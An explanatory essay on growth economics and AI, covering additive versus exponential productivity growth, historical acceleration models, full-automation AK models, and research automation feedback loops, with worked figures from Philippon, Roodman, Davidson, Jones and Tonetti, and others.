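Research effort can't keep doubling every 13 years if it depends on people. It has grown faster than the population because a rising fraction of people do research, but that fraction has a limit. Population growth has also slowed. In the United States, it fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If research effort grew by only 0.7 per cent a year, long-run growth would be 0.7 ÷ 3.1, or a little over 0.2 per cent a year.

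If research effort stopped growing, productivity would keep rising, but more and more slowly. With the same φ, its growth would drop from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent within 13 years and to 0.5 per cent within 50. Productivity would be 1.5 times its starting level after 50 years, compared with 2.4 times on the old trend. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers such a slowdown highly plausible as population growth declines this century.

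AI systems that do research would add to R even if the number of human researchers stopped rising. So growth could stay near 2 per cent after AI arrives and still be much faster than it would have been without AI.

### Growth in equal steps

A straight line may describe recent productivity better than an exponential curve. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of about 2.5 per cent a year at first, half that after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1 per cent after 60 years. Additive growth would produce the slowdown that economists have long tried to explain, without any further cause.

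Philippon fitted both curves to US data for 1947–83 and used them to forecast 1984–2019. They fit the first period equally well, but in the second, actual TFP stayed close to the additive forecast and fell far below the exponential one. He then repeated the test year by year over a longer period and for 23 countries, letting the estimated trend change as new data arrived. The table gives the typical forecast error as a percentage of average TFP:

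| Data | Years ahead | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive forecasts were better than the exponential ones in all 23 countries. They also worked for Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 and the exponential forecasts were far too high.

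*Is Growth Additive?*, a follow-up by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), reaches the same conclusion with a different test. (Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) The paper starts by giving the additive model a probability of only 10 per cent, then updates it according to how well each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead. US data up to 1960 hardly change the probability, but data up to 2022 raise it to close to 100 per cent. The additive model also forecasts better in 22 of the 23 countries.

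A commenter in the thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a reanalysis with two objections: that exponentials fit better over longer periods, and that the additive model's advantage in recent data comes mainly from assumptions about random errors. Jones and colleagues largely answer the second. They let the size of the errors change over time and, separately, compared the forecasts without error bands. The additive model did better both times, with an average squared error less than half the exponential model's.

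The objection about longer periods is stronger, because a single straight line can't describe several centuries. Philippon finds that the yearly increase in TFP became larger around 1650 and 1830 in Britain and around 1930 in the United States. Large-scale use of electricity and the combustion engine probably caused the American change. The British dates are less certain because he had to estimate productivity from income per person. As a share of TFP at the time, the new yearly increase was 0.35 per cent after 1650, 0.8 per cent after 1830 and 3.3 per cent after 1930.

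TFP grows by equal amounts only between technological revolutions, and each revolution so far has raised the growth rate. Philippon puts the chance of a new break at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, or 18 to 33 per cent over 40 years. This estimate is based on only three events and uses no information about AI. A break can also take a long time to recognise. Philippon calculates that a statistician in Britain would not have noticed the 1830 break until about 1850.

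When TFP grows in equal steps, income per person rises by larger and larger amounts, because higher productivity makes additional machines worthwhile. The percentage growth of income still falls toward zero. Philippon shows that over 130 years of US data, a quadratic curve fits income per person slightly better than an exponential. The nearly straight line on the logarithmic chart is therefore compatible with additive TFP.

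The two models start to differ noticeably after a few decades. If the population stays constant, Philippon's exponential forecast is that US GDP will double between 2020 and 2060, with a range of 60 to 160 per cent growth. The additive forecast is 59 per cent growth, with a range of 42 to 76 per cent.

In the idea equation, a φ of zero and constant research effort would produce equal steps. But research effort has risen a great deal, which should have made the steps larger. Philippon acknowledges that his model doesn't solve this puzzle. His tests are good evidence against extending the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s into the future, but they don't explain what determines the size of the steps.

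### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

The percentage growth rate of world output has risen over thousands of years. According to the estimates Davidson uses, it first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent a year within decades.

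A simple equation for such a path is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are positive constants. A larger economy then grows faster, so each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 years, the next ones take 15, 7.5 and so on, and all of them together take only 60. Output therefore becomes infinite at a definite date. The time remaining is

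years to infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and halved within about 50 years.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation for the pattern. More people have more ideas, and an idea such as a better farming method can help everyone at once. When most people lived near subsistence, better methods produced more food, which supported more people. Kremer's estimates use population data that go back a million years and stop in 1960. They imply that each doubling of population raised the population growth rate about 2.3-fold.

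Roodman extends this reasoning to an economy that invests part of its output in every input to production. Suppose workers, machines, skills and technology all double. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. If people keep investing the same fraction of output, they can now add four times as much to each input as before. Every input then triples, and output rises ninefold. In such an economy, a constant growth rate is a rare special case. Standard models avoid acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at rates that don't depend on output.

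Roodman fitted a version of the model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The fitted model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, and a 50 per cent chance of infinite output by 2047.

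In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman interprets his model's projection of infinite output as a sign, rather than a forecast, that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. When he adds natural resources that production uses up to the model, the simulated boom ends in a crash.

The dates are also too early, even if the equation is right. The model calculates today's growth from the size of the economy, not from recent growth rates. By the formula above, reaching infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, but the actual rate was around 3 per cent. Starting from the actual rate with the same B, the equation without random shocks reaches 30 per cent growth in the mid-2070s and infinity around 2080.

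### Why some sums speed up and others slow down

Growth can also accelerate without any feedback from output to ideas. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as a combination of hunting, farming and industry. Each grew at a roughly constant rate, about 100 times as fast as the one before. One version of the model adds up several exponential curves.

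When total output is a simple sum of its parts, the fastest-growing part always ends up making up most of the total, however small it was at the start. Suppose an old way of producing things grows by 0.1 per cent a year and a new one by 5 per cent, but the new one starts with only 0.1 per cent of output. Total growth is about 0.1 per cent at first. After 100 years, the new activity makes up 12 per cent of output and total growth is 0.7 per cent. After 200 years, it makes up 95 per cent of output and total growth is 4.7 per cent.

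With weak links, the slowest-growing activity limits total growth instead. At σ = 0.5, the new activity's share would shrink as its output became abundant, and total growth would stay near 0.1 per cent. This does not happen in a simple sum, where the activities are perfect substitutes and more of the new can fully replace the old.

Hanson's curves therefore suggest rapid growth from AI only if machine output can replace human work. He says the economy might double in days if AI or something else started another growth mode like the earlier ones, but that the data suggest this only weakly. His caution is fair, since three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict a third.

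### How much the ancient data can support

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars) by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400 per person. One of his sources puts the uncertainty of its population estimates at 100 per cent for that date, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

Errors in the estimates of ancient output have surprisingly little effect on when Roodman's model projects that output will become infinite. When he lowers or raises the whole series in line with its uncertainty, changing the oldest figures most, the median date moves only to 2050 or 2043. But this test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it can't show whether growth rose gradually or in one jump.

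Davidson acknowledges in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500. Yakovenko finds in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that population growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If so, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from a single episode, the Industrial Revolution and the centuries around it.

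Roodman's own checks also suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break. When he fits the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths. By the same test, output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990. A correct model would not err in the same direction several times in a row.

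The historical record also contains few independent observations. Europe and Asia make up most of the world total throughout, and many historical population estimates copy or adjust earlier ones. Kremer partly avoided this problem by comparing five regions that had little contact with each other before 1500. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. This supports the link between population and ideas, but not any particular growth curve or date.

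The most important objection is that the feedback has stopped. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so new ideas still made people richer but no longer led to larger populations. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Davidson argues that growth should have stopped accelerating soon after the feedback ended, and in the leading economies it did.

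The idea equation can therefore explain both the ancient acceleration and the modern straight line. As long as population rose with output, so did the number of people with ideas, and growth accelerated. Once population no longer depended on output, research effort grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did productivity. Under this explanation, the past century is evidence against simply extending the ancient curve, but not evidence that growth can never accelerate again.

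### Could AI restore the feedback?

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by taking the place of population in the old loop, so that research effort again rises with output. If AI systems could do research as well as people, their discoveries would lead to better chips, more efficient software and more wealth to build computers. All of these would increase the number of AI systems, which would make further discoveries.

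Growth could still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's illustrative model, where output pays for all inputs, constant output is unstable for any φ above about −9, and growth accelerates once the economy is large enough to grow. Adapting Bloom and colleagues' calculation to his model, Roodman gets a φ of −3, well above that limit. Harder research slows growth a great deal when the number of researchers is fixed or grows slowly, but much less when every increase in output pays for more researchers.

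Davidson specifies that, for the loop to work, AI would have to go beyond helping scientists and replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories. If some essential tasks stay with people, they could hold back the whole process. Roodman's dates are a poor guide to when AI will reach that point, because they come from a curve fitted to historical data on human population and output, which contains no information about progress in AI.

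In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 per cent or more. This was roughly the product of a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough and a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. He also gave a probability of at least 25 per cent to a slowdown in which the world economy grows by 1.4 per cent a year, doubling in about 50 years.

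After five more years of rapid AI progress, the first estimate of 30 per cent looks too low. Raising it to 80 per cent and keeping the second at one in three would increase the probability of explosive growth to about 27 per cent. The second estimate is harder to update, because it depends on whether there would still be essential tasks that machines can't do.

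## What changes when machines can do every task in production

As long as production needs people, building more machines brings diminishing returns. Suppose an economy's machines are worth 2.86 times its yearly output, so each dollar of machines goes with $0.35 of output a year. If the number of machines doubles overnight and the workforce stays the same, then with a capital share of a third and σ = 1, output rises by only 26 per cent, and output per dollar of machines falls to $0.22. If people invest 20 per cent of output, they now buy 4.4 cents of new machines for every dollar of old ones, which is less than the 5 cents that wear out, so the stock shrinks back.

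If machines can do every task, the new machines no longer have to share the same workers, and doubling the machines doubles output. Economists call this the AK model, after its formula

Y = A × K

where K is the amount of capital and A, in this model, is output per unit of capital. People invest part of the output in new machines while some of the old ones wear out, so

growth = saving rate × A − depreciation

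Suppose people save 20 per cent of output, machines produce their own value each year (A = 1) and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 15 per cent a year (0.20 × 1 − 0.05) and doubles every five years. Growth depends only on how fast machines can produce more machines, and no longer on the number or skills of workers.

| Output per dollar of machines | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
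|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | 2% | 9% |
| $0.50 | 5% | 15% |
| $1 | 15% | 35% |
| $2 | 35% | 75% |

The top row shows that full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. If the machines that replaced people were so expensive that output per dollar stayed at $0.35, the economy would keep growing at 2 per cent.

Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth speeds up if A rises. If A starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent a year, output growth starts at 20 per cent and passes 30 per cent after about eight years.

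### Three long-run cases

The AK model describes an economy in which machines have taken over the last task. Jones and Tonetti compare this with two alternatives:

| | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines never take over some tasks | Falls to the rate at which people improve | 0% |
| The tasks left to people shrink toward zero but never disappear | Steady or explosive, depending on the details | About 36% in their main simulation |
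| Machines take over every task by some date | Explosive | 100% |

For the first case, they suggest tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Suppose such tasks make up 5 per cent of the total and machines do the other 95 per cent with infinite productivity. Output then rises by a factor of

20^(σ/(1−σ))

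which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. This is about as much as 65 years of growth at 2 per cent. Afterwards, growth falls to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. The capital share goes to zero because what the machines make is so abundant that it costs almost nothing.

The factor of 3.6 is based on the assumptions that the automated tasks make up 95 per cent of today's income and that nobody changes jobs. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023 and accounted for 42 per cent of income. From that starting point, their model implies that output would rise 2.2-fold if nobody changed jobs, and 8.5-fold if all the displaced workers moved into the last 5 per cent of tasks and did them as well as the people already there. Output is limited in both cases, but the limit depends heavily on retraining.

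If machines can do every task, wages eventually rise so high that machines are cheaper than workers for all of them. The economy then follows the AK model, in which A keeps rising as machines improve.

When the share of tasks done by humans shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth can remain finite, as it does on the steady path of Aghion and colleagues, but Jones and Tonetti have constructed examples in which it explodes. Korinek and Suh (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by ranking tasks by complexity. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough more complex tasks for humans to do, but if the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually do all of it and wages collapse.

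Early growth data may not show which case applies. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where machines keep improving at their historical pace and automation extends to research, the growth paths for the three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Any tasks that people keep permanently need not limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, separates work that is essential for growth from work the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Output then grows in step with computing power. A worker's pay can't stay above the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, so labour's share of income falls toward zero.

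### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments that AI could raise growth to 30 per cent a year or more. One is the feedback from output to research, which the next section covers. The other two don't require research to speed up.

The first of these is that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. A new human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, whereas an economy can build AI workers as fast as it can pay for them. Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant technology, a labour share of 70 per cent and AI that can do any worker's job. With figures for the US workforce and capital stock, they find that growth exceeds 30 per cent if

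cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that enough hardware to match the human brain, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, actually costs $15,000 too.

In this model, growth is proportional to the saving rate and falls as AI workers get more expensive. Ignoring depreciation, the same formula gives these rates at a saving rate of 20 per cent:

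| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $7,500 | 49% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $30,000 | 18% |
| $60,000 | 11% |
| $150,000 | 6% |

The $15,000 estimate covers computing but not robotics. If the average AI worker also needed $45,000 of robotics, growth would be 11 per cent, before subtracting depreciation. The estimate of the brain's computing speed is uncertain too, and AI software may use hardware less efficiently than the brain does. The calculation is therefore good evidence for growth well above 2 per cent after full automation, but weaker evidence for 30 per cent. Delays in investment matter less, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth is only slightly slower even if it takes a few years to turn investment into AI workers.

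They also argue that rapid automation could raise output a great deal within a short time, even if people keep some tasks forever and output has a permanent ceiling. If the 3.6-fold gain in Jones and Tonetti's example arrived over ten years, output would grow by nearly 14 per cent a year. Over fifty years, the same gain would add only 2.6 per cent a year.

Trammell and Korinek add that full automation can happen while robots are still expensive. As an economy accumulates ordinary equipment, each worker produces more and wages rise, so replacing a worker becomes more valuable. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, a robot that could do everything an average worker does would be worth building at any price below about $1 million, the price at which it would earn the same return as other equipment.

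Robots that expensive would multiply too slowly to speed up growth much, so rapid growth could begin decades after full automation does. But Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines capable of all work can be built at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas think that AI capabilities are already exploding. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five conditions would all have to hold:

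- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

A list like this can make any outcome look improbable. If five conditions are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 17 per cent. But these conditions are connected, since AI that speeds up research would also speed up automation, and some of them may not be necessary.

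#### Fast automation across the economy

Jones and Tonetti estimate that, historically, machines have taken on 1.7 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year. At that rate, reducing the human share from 19 to 5 per cent would take almost 80 years. To do it in 15 years, machines would have to take on 8.9 per cent a year, five times the historical rate and twice the rate in the computer industry.

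AI capabilities may advance that fast, but firms also have to reorganise work, change contracts and buy equipment. Moll and Imas expect long and variable delays, and say AI differs from a million new workers entering the economy. Their objection is strongest for physical work, where every robot has to be built and installed.

However, growth could speed up long before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, although growth above 30 per cent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is 15 per cent in 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work.

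Growth this fast would be hard to sustain with partial automation if tasks are weak links. At σ = 0.3, making 30 per cent of tasks infinitely productive raises output by 17 per cent if workers stay in their current tasks. The gain is 66 per cent if labour is the only input and displaced workers are equally productive in the remaining tasks. Even the larger gain equals less than three years of growth at 20 per cent a year, so more automation would have to follow quickly.

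#### Industries that supply themselves

Another reply is that automation may not have to reach the whole economy. Suppose AI and robots run the mines, power plants, chip factories and construction firms needed to make more AI and robots. These industries could reinvest their output in themselves and grow at their own pace, however slowly hospitals and schools adopted AI. Even if they started very small, they would eventually make up most of the economy if they kept growing faster than the rest.

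*The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates how long this would take. About 13 per cent of US GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing. If the economy invested that much in the self-supplying industries, total output would double in about five years. If it invested only 0.1 per cent of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. The industries need roughly seven more doublings to make up for the 130-fold smaller investment, and the delay is seven years, so they must be doubling about once a year.

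For these estimates, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* assumes that the hardest problem has been solved and research has already produced AI and robots that can replace workers. It also assumes that the AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. It argues that chips would probably not be the bottleneck, because chip production is a fairly small part of the capital required and could be expanded to make up for long delivery times.

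The industries must also supply nearly everything they need. If they depend on even one essential input that only people can make, and nothing can replace it, they can't outgrow its supply for long. The argument is therefore weaker over the next few years, when robot factories will still need human technicians, permits and specialised parts from ordinary firms. But it is a good answer to the claim that slow adoption in most of the economy rules out fast growth in the total.

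#### Explosive progress in technology

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that falling research productivity severely undercuts forecasts based on the AK model. This is a good objection to forecasts of ever-rising growth, which require machines to keep improving. It doesn't rule out steady growth at 15 per cent, which requires no technical progress. As the example at the start of this section shows, an economy in which A is already 1 can grow that fast by building more of the same machines.

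Explosive research is therefore unnecessary once machines are cheap and can do everything. It matters more for how soon machines reach that point, because today's robots are far from it and would have to improve very quickly to get there within 10 to 15 years.

#### Losses from cyber incidents

In the AK formula, regular destruction of capital works like extra depreciation. To reduce growth from 15 to below 10 per cent, cyber incidents would have to destroy more than 5 per cent of all capital every year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, so that would be over $3.5 trillion a year. A single disaster of this size would lower output once, and growth could then resume.

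Direct damage from attacks is therefore unlikely to keep growth in single digits, though fear of attacks could have a larger effect. If firms refuse to connect AI to power grids, banks or factories until they trust its security, automation will be slower.

#### Buyers and investors

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competing firms can automate more than is good for any of them, because the workers they replace are also customers. Suppose ten equal firms share a market. Replacing a worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends $40,000 a year less on the ten firms' products. The firm loses only $4,000 of those sales, so it automates. Its rivals lose the other $36,000. If each dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit, the ten firms together are $10,000 a year worse off.

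In the model, wage cuts, transfers and giving workers shares in firms may not solve the problem, but a tax on automation can. The effect can persist across the whole economy if workers and firms are slow to adjust.

Lower spending by workers doesn't have to reduce total demand, however. The savings from automation become income for the firms' owners, who may buy other goods or invest in new machines. In the AK economy, that investment drives growth. Total demand falls only if the owners' added consumption and investment together are less than the spending lost from workers.

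*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's website, describes how advanced AI could cause output to fall. In its scenario, most people can't afford what machines make and the few who can already have all they want, so firms cut production and investment. Output falls even though the economy could produce more. The essay also cites a model in which automation reduces saving so much that the capital stock shrinks.

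Trammell and Korinek's analysis shows how strong the first of these assumptions is. In the standard theory of saving,

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If machines return 95 per cent a year after depreciation, impatience is 2 per cent and η is 2, people want their consumption to grow by 46 per cent a year. They would have to save about half of output to make that possible. As machines improve and returns rise, growth keeps accelerating unless η also rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. In plain words, investors have to become satiated.

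Real savers may not plan this carefully. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on capital income now save more than people who live on wages, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to them. If retirees own most of the capital, saving could fall instead.

In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth after automation is either 11.7 or 2.2 per cent, depending on how saving responds (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). The AK example gives a similar range. With A at 1, growth falls from 15 to 2 per cent if the saving rate drops from 20 to 7 per cent.

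### What stays scarce

Moll and Imas's remaining condition is that people keep spending on what machines produce. People could instead shift their spending to things machines can't make more abundant, such as land, raw materials and the company of other people.

Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, and Trammell and Korinek say this share isn't noticeably rising. If it stays at 5 per cent after full automation, machines earn the other 95 per cent. By Zeira's formula, technical progress of 1 per cent a year then leads to annual growth of 20 per cent. At a resource share of 10 per cent, growth would still be 10 per cent.

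The formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else, is 1. If σ is below 1, resources are weak links, and their share of income rises toward 100 per cent and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in low concentrations, so miners could extract much more with enough energy.

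Exponential growth would use up even this margin fairly quickly. Energy use that grew by 15 per cent a year would reach the total supply of sunlight in about 61 years. Natural limits are therefore a strong argument against a century of such growth but a weak one against 15 years. Over 15 years, the number of power plants and mines would limit growth more than the amount of sunlight or ore, because new plants and mines take years to plan and build.

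Some services may stay scarce because buyers want a person to provide them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. They compare such work to horses and sailboats, which people still spend a good deal of money on even though engines have replaced them for most purposes.

How much these services slow growth depends on whether their share of spending rises. Suppose they start at 20 per cent of spending and their quantity never grows, while the quantity of everything else grows by 15 per cent a year:

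| Year | Automated goods' share, σ = 0.5 | Total growth, σ = 0.5 | Total growth, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 15 | 33% | 4.9% | 12% |

At σ = 0.5, double-digit growth lasts only about five years, but output after 15 years is still 3.4 times its starting level, an average growth rate of 8.4 per cent a year. This result is the best support for Moll and Imas's position because it applies even when the machines work perfectly. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes the related point that most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for.

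The table covers only what people consume, though, and self-supplying industries sell mostly to one another. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but people are still needed to make consumption goods. If σ = 1, the number of machines grows by 15 per cent a year, and machines have a one-third share in making consumption goods, then consumption grows by 5 per cent a year.

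Real GDP also includes the new machines. If investment is 40 per cent of spending and consumption is 60 per cent, GDP grows by 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5, or 9 per cent a year. If investment is 60 per cent, GDP grows by 11 per cent, although household consumption still grows by 5 per cent.

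## What changes when research is automated

Machines in the AK economy improve only if somebody keeps finding new ways to build and use them, and so far people have done that work. If machines take over research too, they create a loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks.

The feedback loop between output and research can fade or speed up. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the extra research this pays for eventually raises it by another 0.5 per cent. The following rounds add 0.25 per cent, then 0.125, and the total increase approaches 2 per cent. If the first 1 per cent instead leads to another 1.5 per cent, each round is larger than the one before, and growth explodes.

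### Machines that find ideas

Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to research itself. Researchers find earlier work, run experiments, analyse data and solve equations, and machines can do some of these tasks. The combined effort of people and machines enters the idea equation, in which φ represents whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

Suppose people do 50 out of 100 research tasks and machines take over 10 of the 50. The same researchers now work on 40 tasks, so each task gets 25 per cent more researchers. If machines are abundant and σ between research tasks is 0.5, total research effort rises by 56 per cent. At a φ of −2, close to the estimates for the US economy, productivity ends up 16 per cent above its old path and then grows at its old rate. At σ = 1, the same automation would raise the growth rate permanently.

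If automation continues, so do the gains. When machines take over a fraction x of the remaining research tasks every year, and twice the effort produces twice the ideas (λ = 1),

growth of ideas = (x ÷ (1−σ) + growth in the number of researchers) ÷ (1−φ)

With x at 1.7 per cent, σ at 0.3 and φ at −2, ideas grow by 0.8 per cent a year even if the number of researchers stays constant. Automating research can therefore offset the slowdown in research workforce growth caused by slower population growth.

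Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. They prove that output becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero. Growth in the same equations instead slows toward zero if φ is −2, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the economy can add machines to look for them.

For an explosion at such a φ, machines must also produce many of the goods. At σ = 1, and if productivity rises in proportion to ideas, the condition is

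fraction of research tasks automated > (1−φ) × fraction of goods tasks left to people

If φ is −2 and people still do 20 per cent of the tasks in making goods, machines must do more than 60 per cent of research. If people do a third or more of the goods tasks, even fully automated research is not enough.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the earlier paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, asks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) how much faster a fixed research budget could produce results. About two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines, buildings and materials. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in everything except the people would make research 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI can do only half of the non-human part, because laboratories still need microscopes and particle accelerators, the factor is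 1.44.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks and that AI improves every machine task, old and new:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research, machines 10 times as productive | Speed of research, machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
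| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 9.6 times | 56 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress happen ten times as fast. However intelligent AI is, it cannot do this unless it takes over about half of the tasks that people still do. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how productive the machines have to be to reach the tenfold speedup.

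He bases his choice of σ on an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complementarity in all of them, with a median equivalent to σ = 0.5. That study measured how researchers combine with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about how people combine with machines. He adds that economists' understanding has advanced far more slowly than the computers they use.

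A speed-up also fades as ideas get harder to find. With a φ of −2, if research effort rose tenfold and then grew as before, productivity would eventually be only 2.2 times as high as on its old path. Most of the gain would come in the first decades.

### Two simulations of the loop

Jones and Tonetti model the whole loop. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and each new idea makes machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Tasks are weak links in both research and production, with σ at 0.3, as in their historical estimates.

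The strength of the loop is a single number, Φ (a capital phi, distinct from the φ in the idea equation). It measures how much output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. In the first of two versions, 1 per cent more research leads to a third of a per cent more ideas. Each per cent of ideas makes people 0.5 per cent more productive and machines 4.13 per cent more productive, which gives

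Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

The factor of 0.57 is the long-run capital share of 36 per cent divided by the labour share of 64 per cent. It accounts for the extra machines that people buy when output rises.

At Φ = 0.95, every round of the loop is 5 per cent smaller than the previous one, so a single push eventually fades. Population growth supplies a new push every year, because more people produce more output and thus pay for more research. Growth of income per person settles at

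Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 per cent, this is 19 per cent a year. At Φ = 1 or above, the rounds no longer shrink, and growth explodes if the population is growing. Above 1, it explodes even with a constant population.

The first version matches machine improvement in private business as a whole, while the second assumes that the entire economy behaves like the computer industry:

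| | AI continues past patterns | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine improvement minus human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Very long run | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

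The bottom row assumes that every task is eventually automated. If people keep some tasks permanently, growth in both versions eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

Growth takes a very long time to approach 19 per cent because the tasks left to people hold back output, and the number of those tasks shrinks only slowly. Even in the computer version, the explosion takes about 40 years. That version starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, but US income per person grew by only 1.8 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it can describe the future only if the acceleration starts later.

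Whether Φ is above or below 1 depends on very uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With human improvement of 0.5 per cent and output growth of 3 per cent, the results are:

| Tasks automated each year, as a share of those people still do | Φ at σ = 0.3 | Φ at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
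| 1.7% | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% | 2.07 | 2.83 |

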